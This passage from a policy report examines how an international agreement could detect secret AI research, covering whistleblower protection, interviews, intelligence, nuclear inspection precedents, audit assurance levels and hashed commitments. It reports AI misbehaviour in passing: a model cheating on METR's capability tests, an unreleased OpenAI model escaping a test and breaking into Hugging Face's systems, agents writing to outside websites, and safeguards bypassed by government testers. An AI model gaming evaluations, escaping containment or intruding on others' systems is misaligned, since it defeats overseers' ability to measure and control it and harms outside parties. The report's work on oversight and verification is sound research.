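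Reporting has to be safe as well. Encrypted messages offer little protection to someone whose computer the state controls or whose home it watches. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that employees visit a building guarded by the verifier. The developer would have to send relevant staff regularly, and all visits would be the same length, so that visiting would not identify anyone as an informant. The developer might send impostors, but the verifier could check their identities against published papers and test whether they know their supposed jobs. The impostors could also report the deception.

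Money is another incentive. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties that their information brings in. Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which three people revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' funds. The bank paid $415 million and the whistleblowers received $83 million. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests also offering asylum to AI whistleblowers and their families. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* adds that people who work on a secret project may be motivated by their own fear of what it could produce.

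Rewards can also attract false accusations. If 0.1% of an honest company's 5,000 employees made one each year, the verifier would receive five a year. Baker and colleagues propose paying only for reports that the verifier can confirm independently.

### Interviews

The evidence from interviews is usually a contradiction. For example, one engineer says the team finished a run in May, while another remembers working on it in July. Accomplices have to agree on a story and keep to it under unexpected questions. Five accomplices have 10 pairs of accounts that must match, and 20 have 190, so a larger conspiracy is harder to coordinate even if everyone in it is loyal.

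Interviews fail when the conspirators prepare well or when the verifier talks only to employees who know nothing about the conspiracy. The developer can also object to questions that touch on trade secrets. Baker and colleagues would limit interviews to an agreed list of topics, which protects secrets but makes answers easier to rehearse.

Better lie detection would help. However, Scher notes that research has not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening, although the CIA and the National Security Agency require them for all staff. He thinks even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them.

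The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a precedent by allowing inspectors to interview a facility's staff. For AI researchers, Scher suggests that the person's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. If that country runs the secret project, a researcher involved in it would be questioned in front of their employer, so the verifier would also need some private contact with researchers.

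### National intelligence

Intelligence services may detect a project by intercepting a message, hacking a computer or recruiting a source. Unlike interviews, these methods do not depend on the suspected state's cooperation. More insiders mean more messages to intercept and more people to recruit, but a small, disciplined group that avoids ordinary communications leaves few opportunities for either.

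Scher expects secret AI research to be harder to find than secret weapons programmes were, because only the chips and data centres leave a noticeable physical trace. He suggests that intelligence services start with the people who have the skills to advance the most capable models, perhaps tens of thousands worldwide. Their hiring, chip rentals and publications can all be informative. He also lists sting operations, in which agents pose as recruiters for a covert project or as customers for its chips.

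Other countries find intelligence hard to check because services rarely reveal their sources. Baker and colleagues argue that in an agreement between the United States and China, a smaller state could still rely on the two to watch each other, because both have strong reasons to do so. This works less well if the accusing state has a motive to exaggerate.

### Projects with few people

All three layers become less effective as projects need fewer people. Scher cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic improvements used in Llama 3 and the leading Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 were developed with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. A handful of researchers could do such work on a single server, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every machine of that size. Testing whether an idea still works at large scale takes many more chips, which exposes the project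 to the other checks.

Automation also reduces the number of insiders who could reveal a violation. Scher expects AI systems to do much, perhaps all, of AI research by the time an agreement takes effect, and copies of a model would not confide in friends or seek asylum as human researchers might. Baker and colleagues expect that some people would remain as managers, builders and maintenance staff. They also suggest requiring AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A developer could remove this behaviour, but a person would have to do it and could then become a whistleblower.

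### What nuclear inspectors missed and found

Nuclear safeguards show how much inspections depend on where inspectors may look. Before 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared and found it where Iraq said it was. The declaration was correct but incomplete, because Iraq was also secretly developing ways to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly at the same research centre, in buildings that inspectors could not routinely enter. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had to accept far more intrusive inspections, and information from a defector and foreign intelligence helped inspectors uncover the programme.

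The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that it approved in 1997. States that accept it declare more of their activities, including the manufacture of enrichment equipment, and inspectors may visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice. Inspectors may also take environmental samples there by wiping surfaces with a cloth. A laboratory then checks the cloth for tiny particles of nuclear material, which are very hard to clean away. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235, so a particle with a much higher share suggests either enrichment at the site or contaminated equipment.

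Inspectors had already used sampling in North Korea, before the protocol existed. Later cases often began with a tip:

| Case | Who first pointed to it | What inspectors contributed |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1992 | The agency, from its own samples | The samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared |
| Natanz, Iran, 2002 | An exiled opposition group | Samples contained highly enriched uranium, and Iran later admitted undeclared enrichment tests |
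| Syria, 2007 | Israel, which bombed the suspected reactor | Samples from the site contained processed uranium |
| Fordow, Iran, 2009 | Western governments, days after Iran had told the agency of the site | Inspectors visited the site and monitored it |

Baker and colleagues likewise note that the agency has often learned of violations from national agencies instead of discovering them itself. Inspectors were best at testing a suspicion once they had a place to visit, but states could still deny them access, as North Korea did in 1993 when it refused a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. The protocol binds only states that accept it. Iran began applying it in 2003 without ratifying it and stopped in 2006.

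An AI agreement could copy the wider access but not the sampling, because a training run leaves no dust to collect. It leaves files, logs and payment records, which a developer can delete, and the memories of the people involved.

### Inspections that no state has requested

On paper, the Chemical Weapons Convention provides stronger inspection powers than nuclear safeguards do. According to Scher, a member state can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in any other member state, which has no right to refuse. No state has demanded such an inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997.

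One likely reason states have not used their right to request an inspection is that a request amounts to a public accusation. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks reckless, and even a state that trusts its intelligence may not want to reveal how it got it. The right may still have deterred some violations, but nobody can tell how many, and the procedure has never been tested in practice on an unwilling host.

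For AI, Scher proposes warrants approved by an international judge whose appointment the host country has accepted. This would shift part of the burden away from the accuser. An agreement could also make some short-notice visits routine, with sites chosen partly at random, so that a visit would not by itself imply suspicion. Permanently stationed inspectors avoid the problem altogether. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors full-time at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher suggests doing the same at companies capable of prohibited AI research.

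### What auditors of AI companies can see

Today's outside assessors of AI models have much less access than that. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies and places the best existing practice at level 1.

| Level | Duration and estimated cost | Could the auditor find a hidden training run? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | No; the auditor largely accepts the company's statements |
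| 2 | Months; $1 million or more | No; the auditor sees samples of logs and interviews staff, but assumes the company is not deceiving it |
| 3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Yes for major runs, if compute accounting works |
| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Yes, even for relatively small runs |

Levels 3 and 4 rely on interviews and the technical methods described in earlier sections. Level 4 adds unannounced inspections and rewards for reporting unaccounted-for computing. In January 2026 the researchers thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon.

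They also warn of "portfolio blindness". A company has many models at once, including research versions, special versions for customers and internal tools with wider permissions. An audit can correctly find the best-known product safe but miss a riskier system that nobody showed the auditor.

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, lists its assessments in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Between March 2023 and September 2026, the list has 12 assessments done in partnership with companies and three done without company involvement, all three of Chinese models with openly published weights. In every case, METR assessed models it had been told about or could download.

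In a recent partnership, OpenAI gave METR (2026) remote access to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a version without safeguards, and the model's unedited reasoning. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire and told METR about internal incidents. METR's own main test was inconclusive because the model often cheated. Depending on how the testers counted the cheating, the model could complete half of all tasks that take a skilled person 11 hours, or half of those that take more than 270 hours. METR relied partly on test scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far beyond existing ones.

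OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information. METR says it changed none of its conclusions because of OpenAI's review, but cautions that the public should not treat the assessment as "robust formal oversight".

Safeguards can change after assessors finish testing them. The UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, so outsiders had only the company's word that the fix worked.

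Auditors may receive staff statements second-hand. Anthropic based its claim that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research mainly on a survey of 16 employees. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), five of them first gave answers that pointed to a higher risk. Anthropic contacted these five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered that question, so METR called the statement inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it.

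METR saw only summaries of those follow-up conversations, but a verifier that wants to use staff as a source has to talk to them itself. METR found no sign of strong pressure on the employees, but noted that people may find it harder to give an alarming answer in conversation than in a survey. It agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, though mainly because of evidence from outside the company's report.

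### What has come out anyway

People affected by undisclosed activity have sometimes brought it to light. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into some of its systems and that it did not know which model was responsible. The model was identified five days later, when OpenAI announced that it was one of its own unreleased models and had escaped from a test. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the sequence.

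The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees had warned top executives about weaknesses months before. The executives told them that tests had to go ahead quickly to keep releases on schedule. The warnings went no further, which is the kind of failure Baker and colleagues want to prevent by giving employees direct contact with the verifier.

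Journalists have also relied on insiders. Reuters reported that OpenAI had known about an earlier episode of agent activity and not disclosed it, according to The Rundown AI's *Earlier OpenAI agent swarm raises fresh safety and disclosure questions*. OpenAI disputed that the episode was hacking, but by 5 September it had acknowledged that its agents had written to several websites. In November, Axios cited more than two dozen sources who said Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far stronger than their public ones, according to Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models* (2026).

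These cases suggest that large companies in open societies find it hard to keep a powerful model or a serious incident secret for long. They are weaker evidence about state projects, where people could be imprisoned for talking to a journalist. They also don't show that any company broke a formal declaration, since no verification agreement required one.

### Tips and commitments together

A tip can make random checks much more likely to find false records by narrowing the search. Suppose a developer has committed to a log of 100,000 jobs, ten of which are false. If the verifier opens 460 entries at random, it has a 4.5% chance of finding a false one. Now suppose an employee reports that something was wrong on one cluster in the second week of March, and the 1,000 entries for that cluster and week include all ten false ones. Opening 460 of those at random gives at least a 99% chance.

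The commitment in turn makes the tip more useful, because the developer fixed the log in March and cannot rewrite it after learning that someone has talked. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had overseen Iraq's weapons programmes. After he defected in 1995, Iraq handed over a large collection of documents, but inspectors had no earlier published commitment that could show whether the collection was complete.

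Even if the secret job never appeared in the log, a whistleblower's tip gives the verifier a time and a place. The verifier can compare the work declared for that week with the power readings and the hashes from the network taps. If the site is unlisted, inspectors have to visit it.

Commitments also protect whistleblowers and falsely accused developers. An employee can name an entry to check instead of smuggling out a file, which might be a crime and would identify the source. A developer that faces a false accusation about a declared job can open the entry, or prove the disputed fact in zero knowledge, without revealing the rest of the log. A rumour about a secret building is harder to refute.

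Baker and colleagues describe how employees could check declarations without revealing the contents to the verifier. The developer loads the declarations onto a computer in a jointly guarded room. An employee reads the parts that concern their own work, while a representative of each side supervises without seeing the screen. The verifier takes away only a hash of the declarations and compares it with the one the developer gave elsewhere. If the hashes match, the developer has not shown its staff an honest declaration while giving the verifier the hash of a false one.

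Scher's attestation proposal would fit the same procedure. At regular intervals, five or more employees from different divisions would sign a statement that no prohibited research is under way. If they also signed the hash of the declaration, none of them could later claim to have approved a different version, and each would have a personal reason to read it before signing.

The same method would have helped with Anthropic's survey. If the company had committed to the 16 original answers before it contacted anyone, METR could have asked to open them and compared them with the published summary.

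Whistleblowers may take years to speak up, perhaps until they have changed jobs or left the country. The published hashes will still exist by then, but they are useful only if the developer has kept the data behind them. An agreement therefore needs to require developers to keep that data for a long time.
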